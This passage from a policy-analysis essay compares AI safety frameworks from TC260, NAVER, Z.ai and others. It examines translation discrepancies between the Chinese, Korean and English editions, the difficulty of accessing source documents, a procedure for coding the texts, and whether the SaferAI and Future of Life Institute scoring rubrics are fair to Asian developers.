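Policy documents such as TC260's framework are less exact. Many of their sentences have no subject and begin with a verb such as 鼓励 (encourage), 推动 (promote) or 加强 (strengthen), so the translator has to decide who should act and how firm the instruction is. The Tsinghua glossary includes a Chinese sentence, credited to version 2.0, about developers regularly testing whether a model could cause a loss of control. In the English beside it, developers "will be required to" carry out these tests, although the Chinese has no word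 for "required".

The glossary's English also reverses a warning about weapons. The Chinese text describes what extremists could do if nobody managed the relevant knowledge effectively. The English begins "Without insufficient management", which literally means that the danger arises when management is sufficient. Most readers would notice the slip, but it might go undetected in an automated search or summary.

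### "Secondary" or "derivative" risks?

Version 3.0 of the TC260 framework is bilingual, with the Chinese text first and the English starting on page 49. The Chinese headings of sections 2.3 and 3.3 both use the word *yansheng* (衍生), but the English table of contents translates it as "secondary" in section 2.3 ("Secondary safety risks from AI") and "derivative" in section 3.3 ("Safeguards against derivative safety risks").

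Readers of the English version could take "secondary" to mean less important, although this class of risks includes AI escaping human control, one of the gravest dangers in the document. They might also mistake "secondary" and "derivative" risks for separate classes and conclude that TC260 listed secondary risks without safeguards and proposed safeguards for derivative risks that it never described.

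TC260 also translates 应对措施 as "countermeasures" in the title of section 3 and as "safeguards" in its subsections. Someone who counted only "safeguards" would miss some of the material on the same measures. In both cases, the Chinese headings show that the terms match.

### NAVER's framework in Korean and English

NAVER's English press release of June 17, 2024, which announced its first framework, names two risks, "severe disempowerment of the human species" and "misuse". The Korean original calls the first risk 통제력 상실 위험 (*tongjeryeok sangsil wiheom*), the risk of losing control, and defines it as a grave risk that humans will be unable to influence AI systems in the future. The phrase about disempowerment appears after that definition, in English and in brackets, so the press release uses a bracketed explanation as the name of the risk.

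| Text | "Loss of control" or 통제력 상실 | "Severe disempowerment of the human species" |
|---|---|---|
| Korean framework, 2024 | 9 | 1 |
| English framework, 2024 | 5 | 1 |
| English press release, 2024 | 0 | 4 |
| English framework 2.0, 2026 | 0 | 0 |

A search for "loss of control" would find nothing in either the press release or the 2026 framework, because NAVER gave the risk another name in 2024 and dropped the category in 2026. The Korean count is also incomplete, because an exact search would miss the one place where NAVER puts a grammatical particle between the two words of the Korean term (통제력을 상실).

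News reports use both names for the same risk. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* uses "loss of control risk", while DT Next's *Naver unveils AI safety framework to respond to possible risks* repeats the wording about disempowerment. A reader who combined the two reports could count three risks instead of two.

The translation also changes what NAVER promises about weapons. The English framework gives "biochemical weaponization" as an example of a special use, and NAVER makes systems for special uses available to authorised users. Read literally, the English would let approved customers use AI to make weapons. The Korean example is the development of biochemical substances (생화학 물질 개발), which could include legitimate chemistry. A comparison based on the English would record that NAVER covers biological and chemical weapons,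 but "partly" is a safer entry based on the Korean.

The Korean text also expresses less concern about loss of control than the English edition does. In Korean, NAVER writes that this risk does not grow steadily as performance improves, although some people think it could arise in more advanced systems. The English edition omits the first point and adds that NAVER takes the risk seriously.

Even the Korean text of the halt condition doesn't make clear whether NAVER meant a delay or an outright ban. In one passage, NAVER says it intends not to deploy systems that have both a special purpose and a high need for safety measures. But in a table in the same text, it withholds systems that need safety measures until it has lowered the risk, with no exception for special purposes. The press release also uses "until", and applies it to such systems "regardless of their intended use". NAVER therefore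 more likely meant a delay.

Either way, NAVER's Korean wording states an intention here. Endings such as -고자 합니다 ("we intend to") and -려고 합니다 ("we plan to") also appear in its rules on testing, and the English edition sometimes translates them as "will" or "should". The English also requires that safeguards "have proven effective" before deployment, while the Korean requires only a judgement that they have reduced the risk enough.

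### Documents that are hard to reach

A researcher outside China may be unable to open the original. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through connections in 14 countries and found that more than half were inaccessible from abroad. About 10% of the sites explicitly blocked foreign visitors, but most of the other failures came from network bottlenecks and fragmented infrastructure, so a page's failure to load is weak evidence that someone wanted to hide it.

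Explanations and notices can be harder to find than the main national documents on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* shows that China's internet regulator has published bilingual editions of versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the TC260 framework, though on separate pages. But SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) gives only a post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, as its original. Ordinary search engines often miss such posts, and the account's owner can delete them.

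Company material is scattered, so the Future of Life Institute had to combine model cards, research papers, benchmark results and survey answers. A Chinese developer might ban weapons research in its terms of service, publish a test result in a model card and file its safety assessment with the regulator. A search for "safety framework" could miss all three, and outsiders might never see the filing.

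A company's web page for its framework sometimes doesn't include the framework's text. G42's page, for example, has a short description and a download button, so anyone who saved only that page would have no thresholds or halt conditions to compare.

Companies and authorities also replace texts with newer versions. NAVER now calls its 2024 framework "Beta". The current PDF closes with a section on future work, which includes a promise to work closely with the Frontier Model Forum. An English web version that NAVER published in August 2024 lacks this section. The June press release describes some of the same plans, so the section may have been in the Korean text from the start and was added to the English edition later.

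The AIIA commitments have changed too. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the 2025 edition put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not join that round. Saying that DeepSeek signed the AIIA commitments is therefore accurate only for the 2024 text. Thirteen companies have also signed separate AIIA commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to AI Safety in China, and readers could confuse these with the general pledge.

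### Translations and archives

CSET's translations are the most helpful for reading a single document. The translators give the Chinese for difficult terms and link to an archived copy of the original. They also add explanations, for example that "foreign" data in GB/T 45654 includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The main drawback is delay, since CSET's translation of that standard is dated thirteen months after its release.

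AGORA's archive makes many documents easy to search in plain text, but it may omit tables and footnotes. That would be a serious loss for a framework such as NAVER's, which presents its risk grades in a table. AGORA also lists version 1.0 of the TC260 framework as "enacted" on September 1, 2024, but TC260 released this non-binding text on September 9, according to DataGuidance's *TC260 releases AI safety governance framework* (2024).

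ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, translates Chinese sources that few English readers would otherwise see. Ding often translates *anquan* as "safety/security", which avoids choosing between the two meanings too early. However, readers vote on what he covers, and he had read only half of CAICT's 40-page report when he wrote about it. He also corrected his conclusion that CAICT's tests had narrowed in scope. His openness makes the newsletter more useful, but it can't replace the full report.

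Concordia AI publishes faster. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, covered version 3.0 of the TC260 framework in the month of its release. Concordia also publishes an annual report, but both publications are mostly summaries. For example, one issue of the newsletter reports that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. A reader would need the original to check which meaning of *shikong* the think tank intended. Concordia also helped write the Shanghai framework, so it is not a neutral judge of that text.

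METR's excerpts make it easy to compare provisions side by side, but they quickly become outdated, and a provision missing from the excerpts may still appear elsewhere in the document.

Bilingual glossaries help with individual words, but a shared definition does not show which meaning a company or regulator intended in a particular sentence. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, exchanged 20 terms in February 2025 and each defined nine of them.

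### A procedure for coding the documents

The following procedure would prevent most of these errors:

1. Archive the original file as well as the page that links to it.
2. Record the version, the date of issue, the date of any later edit and the date of the translation.
3. Code from the source language, keeping the original sentence beside the English.
4. Have a second reader code the same text independently before the two discuss it.
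5. Mark a provision "absent" only after reading the complete current original. Otherwise, mark it "not found".

Siddiqui and colleagues followed much of this procedure. They coded 44 American and Chinese documents line by line in the original languages, and an editor checked samples. Two authors then independently categorised each overlap between the countries and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They did not calculate a formal measure of agreement, so readers cannot tell how often they first disagreed.

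Correcting for chance matters because percentage agreement can overstate how reliably coders agree. Suppose two readers check 100 provisions, each marks 20 as present, and they agree on 90 overall. Only 15 of the 20 provisions each reader marked as present would be the same. By chance alone, they would agree on about 68 of the 100 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that makes this correction, would be (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

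The last step also limits what anyone can conclude from a missing framework. The Future of Life Institute looked for a DeepSeek framework in public sources and received no answer to its survey, so "not found" is the right entry. NAVER's English edition of its 2026 framework has no loss-of-control category. Because the 2024 English and Korean editions differ, that entry should also remain "not found" until someone has checked the Korean.

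## Are Western scoring systems fair to these frameworks?

Two readers can agree on what a framework says and still disagree about how good it is, because one may care most about a strict halt clause and the other about named officers and outside audits. Outside bodies that score frameworks make such choices in advance by fixing a list of criteria, called a rubric. Two of the most detailed rubrics come from SaferAI, the French non-profit that advised G42, and the Future of Life Institute. Both organisations are Western, and the Asian developers they assess, apart from G42, mostly score poorly.

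### SaferAI's 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored the same twelve developers that METR surveyed, using NAVER's 2024 text and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI read only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers.

The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers the dangers a developer looks for and how it models them. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the developer will accept and which measurements would show that the risk is close to that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides, who checks and what outsiders learn.

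Each criterion receives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
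| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| NAVER | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
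| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The figure in the last row is three times the median, so most developers could improve a lot by borrowing from one another. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can also copy arrangements that other industries have used for decades.

Two provisions account for about a third of NAVER's 10% total. SaferAI gave NAVER 90% for its testing schedule and 90% for having the board or its risk committee make final decisions. The schedule is worth 1.25% of the overall score (25% of a group of criteria that makes up 40% of monitoring, which is half of treatment, which is a quarter of the total), so it earned NAVER about 1.1 points. The same calculation gives about 2.3 points for the board's role. NAVER's 2026 framework keeps the board's role but drops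 the schedule, and that change alone would lower the total to about 9%.

G42's third place deserves more caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as it discloses in a footnote. G42 was the only developer to score highly for a management-level risk committee (90%), and it had the highest score for external audits (90%). Even if both scores fell to zero, G42 would still have about 21%, above the median and level with Meta. But a scorer with no part in the drafting might have marked other provisions differently.

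SaferAI acknowledges that its scores reflect whether a framework contains a commitment, but not whether the process is well designed or the company carries it out. G42 got a 90% audit score for promising yearly external audits, though its first transparency report still described them in the future tense.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers much more than frameworks. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every domain.

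The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The framework grade therefore makes up only a sixth of the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Published framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
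| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | C- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

Small differences in these scores mean little. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI 1.17, Z.ai 1.12, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud 0.98. Seven months later, xAI had fallen below both Z.ai and Alibaba, and DeepSeek had lost more than half its score. Some of this movement may be due to changes at the companies, and some to two new indicators and a new panel member. Anthropic's score changed by only 0.01 over the same period. The gap between the leaders and the rest is therefore much better established than the order of the companies near the bottom.

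### Where the criteria come from

SaferAI took its criteria from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues, which based them on aviation and nuclear safety. Campos also co-wrote the scoring study. Under the proposal, a developer would first state its risk tolerance, which combines the severity and likelihood of an accident. It would then choose a measurable warning sign and pair it with a level of protection that keeps the risk within that tolerance.

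All twelve developers scored zero on stating a numerical risk tolerance that covers both severity and probability. The aviation industry learned to estimate such figures from many flights and some accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational and attributes some of the low scores to the field being young. The rubric is therefore harsh, but equally harsh on American and Asian companies.

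The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. Under it, developers must always consider four risks: cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SaferAI's risk coverage criterion uses almost the same list. A framework gets no credit under that criterion for addressing discrimination or unsafe consumer services, which would be NAVER's strongest subjects today.

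The Seoul commitments affect both rubrics. SaferAI used them to choose its companies, and its rubric includes a criterion for halting work when safeguards fall short, which the commitments also require. The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for adherence to them. Two of its other indicators cover signing the EU code and reporting under a process set up by the G7, which does not include China.

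To assess frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel assigned the grades. If SaferAI's categories fit Asian companies badly, the institute's would too, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it seems.

They can still produce different rankings. SaferAI places Meta just above Google DeepMind, while the institute places Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI reports that AI Lab Watch, another American scoring project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI attributes the difference to its own focus on written commitments, since other rubrics also count research and model cards. The choice of rubric can therefore change a company's rank considerably even when nationality plays no part.

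### Do state rules earn too little credit?

The Future of Life Institute writes that Chinese companies may publish few voluntary commitments partly because the government expects them to show responsibility in other ways. This is one reason the Institute's own index may be unfair to them. Chinese law can also be much harder to ignore than a company's promise. Penalties under the national rules include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, while Anthropic could rewrite its pause commitment without a financial penalty.

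The panel did see this evidence, because the institute's grading sheets summarise Chinese rules for each domain and sort them by legal force, from national laws down to policy speeches. The institute concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety, which would mean that regulation raised their grades.

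The panel was right not to give much more credit, because the binding rules barely cover severe risks. Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government, according to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, head of an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law.

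The index's criticism of deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" is harder to defend. A Chinese executive could reasonably reply that following the regulator is responsible, and that a company shouldn't decide for itself which dangers matter to the public. This reply would be convincing if the regulator had set limits for weapons uplift or loss of control. Without such limits, a company that waits for guidance has no plan for those risks.

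SaferAI gives no credit for state rules. This can't have hurt Chinese companies, because SaferAI didn't score any of them, but it could matter for NAVER, which now has duties under South Korea's AI Basic Act that its framework doesn't repeat.

### Documents, surveys and language

A rubric based on public documents favours companies that publish a lot. SaferAI reduced this advantage when it stopped counting model cards and research papers, which large developers publish in greater numbers. But the rubric still gives no credit for good practice that a company keeps private, and it gives points for promises that a company may break. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI nevertheless scored 16%, well above NAVER.

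The institute's survey could have the same effect, since a company that answers can supply evidence that outsiders would not find. Only five of the nine companies replied to the 2026 survey, and Z.ai was the only Chinese one. Z.ai scored 0.01 higher overall than Alibaba, which did not reply, and its governance grade was lower than Alibaba's. Answering the survey seems to have made very little difference to Z.ai's grade.

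The current-harms scores offer more support for the complaint about documents. They depend more on how models and companies behave, including safety benchmark results, incident records and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta and xAI, but fell behind both in safety frameworks, where the institute mainly assesses published policies. A reader who looked only at framework scores would therefore underestimate Z.ai's and Alibaba's models.

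Language is a more difficult problem. Only one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works at a Chinese institution. He is a professor at Renmin University and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The institute running the review doesn't report how many reviewers read Chinese, and the panel worked from English grading sheets, so mistakes in translation or selection could affect every grade. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell which domains Zeng graded or whether he disagreed with his colleagues. His presence makes it less likely that the panel misunderstood the Chinese system, but the other reviewers could still outvote him.

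The sheet on frameworks treats DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mostly as a single entry, with the AIIA commitments as their shared text. The index also gives each company the same three recommendations, word for word. A reviewer could easily have graded them as a group.

This grouping led to at least one omission, which probably helped Z.ai. The framework sheet lists Mistral as a signatory of the Seoul commitments but leaves out Z.ai, which also signed them. A reviewer who relied on the sheet alone would have held Z.ai to the more general Chinese pledge and missed that it broke its promise to publish a framework.

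### Did the companies accept these standards?

That promise is a strong answer to the charge that Western organisations imposed their own standard. Z.ai agreed to set thresholds and halt conditions, so it is fair to grade the company on them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that all three Chinese signatories had failed to keep the promise, along with five from other countries.

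Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so this answer doesn't apply to them. But they publish their models' weights, which people anywhere can download. If one of these models gave a beginner substantial help with a pathogen, the resulting outbreak could spread to countries that had no say in the developer's rules. Outsiders therefore have a legitimate interest in how the companies handle that risk. They have less reason to grade the companies on participation in a G7 reporting process.

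Mistral finished last and xAI also received an F, so the panel does fail Western companies. But a panel biased toward Western companies could still fail the weak ones, so its treatment of companies in similar positions is better evidence. In the framework domain, the panel was more generous to two Chinese companies than to a European one. Under the institute's grading scale, an F in this domain means that a company has no credible framework. Mistral and DeepSeek had none and got an F. Z.ai and Alibaba had none either, but got a D- because reviewers gave them some credit for their safety teams.

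### Criteria for less capable developers

Some of SaferAI's criteria make little sense for a company with weak models. For example, a company loses points for lacking proof that a highly autonomous system won't act against its developer, even if the company's models can barely complete a long task on their own.

SaferAI's rubric partly addresses this by giving developers credit for explaining, with good evidence, why they left a risk out. This criterion is worth 5% of the total, the same as the one on risk coverage. NAVER scored zero on it, but could have explained, for instance, that its models performed far below a dangerous level on biology tests. That wouldn't have recovered all the points it lost elsewhere, so the rubric probably still understates how well a modest framework suits a modest developer.

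The objection is weaker for the Chinese companies in the institute's index. The institute chose companies mainly by how strong their models were on a public leaderboard in April 2026. DeepSeek was outside the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3, which came close to or exceeded leading American models at finding software flaws. A company with a model that capable can't reasonably say that frontier criteria don't apply to it.

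### What Chinese tests can add

A comparison could also use Chinese evaluations. CAICT, a state research institute, launched its safety benchmark in April 2024. In July 2025 it ran tests that ChinAI describes as assessments of models used for coding, and it graded eleven of the fifteen Chinese models tested as medium or high risk. A Chinese evaluator is therefore not necessarily more lenient toward Chinese models than a Western one.

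CAICT has found other weaknesses. With Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, it tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. A filter that checks only the final answer could miss this material. CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, which it did not name, produced harmful content at three times the previous rate when testers tried to lure it into doing so.

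The 2026 round covers five areas, from models to the platforms and infrastructure around them. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publish results after tests in June and July. Companies register voluntarily, so they may enter only the models they expect to do well.

Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai framework, runs a risk monitoring platform that also tests models rather than policies. Such tests are most useful for comparing countries when the evaluator gives American and Chinese models the same questions under the same conditions. They can show that a company with an impressive framework has released a dangerous model, or that a company with no framework has released a fairly safe one.

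But a test result describes only the model on the day of the test. Suppose a Chinese model and an American model both score well below a dangerous level in biology. If the American developer has a threshold and the Chinese one does not, only the American developer has said what it will do when its next model scores higher. CAICT's grades and policy scores therefore can't replace each other. Reporting them side by side would be better than averaging them, since a good test result doesn't make up for a missing halt rule.

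### Rescoring one Chinese developer

The next table shows the effect of crediting state rules by scoring Z.ai in three ways on five of SaferAI's criteria. The Z.ai scores are illustrative judgements on SaferAI's scale, while the Anthropic and NAVER scores are SaferAI's own.

The "company texts" column includes the AIIA commitments and Z.ai's survey answers along with any framework. This is generous, because SaferAI's method would exclude both and give Z.ai zero throughout. The next two columns add binding state rules wherever these would raise the score. The content standard for generative AI counts as binding here because regulators use it when they decide on filings.

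| Criterion | Z.ai, company texts | Z.ai, all binding rules | Z.ai, binding rules on severe risk | Anthropic | NAVER, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main severe risks | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Describes thresholds | 10% | 75% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Halts work if safeguards fall short | 0% | 75% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Has a procedure for incidents | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
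| Shares test results | 25% | 50% | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Simple average | 14% | 60% | 16% | 58% | 9% |

Z.ai's own texts earn a little credit because the company told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 about an unpublished threshold and a related policy of notifying a regulator. Most of the credit for incidents comes from the AIIA commitments, because they call for emergency procedures and clear responsibility.

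The second column gives credit for the rules regardless of which risks they address. The filing standard has a long list of risks and a numerical pass mark, and the regulator can keep a public chatbot off the market. Z.ai then moves ahead of Anthropic, but the comparison is lopsided because it counts Chinese law for Z.ai and no American law for Anthropic. If California's deadlines for reporting incidents raised Anthropic from 50% to 75% on that criterion, its average would be 63% and it would lead again.

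In the third column, a rule counts only if it addresses severe risk, and almost all the gains disappear. The pass mark measures mostly objectionable content, so it no longer counts as a threshold. The small gain on halting work comes from the ethics review measures, since a committee might stop a project if it considered severe harm an ethical problem.

Z.ai still scores below Anthropic and OpenAI in the first and third columns, with OpenAI averaging 55% on these criteria. The finding that Z.ai has published neither a threshold nor a halt rule also holds in both columns. Its position relative to weaker American developers is less certain, because a reasonable difference in judgement could move it past Meta and Google DeepMind, which both average 32%. If every score in the third column were one step higher on SaferAI's scale, Z.ai would average 35%.

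The second column lists obligations that carry penalties, so the claim that Chinese developers face few constraints is wrong. But most of these obligations address something other than severe risk.

Z.ai could also improve its score without waiting for new laws. If it published its threshold and a commitment to stop when a model exceeded that threshold, and scored 50% on each, its average in the first column would rise from 14% to 32%.
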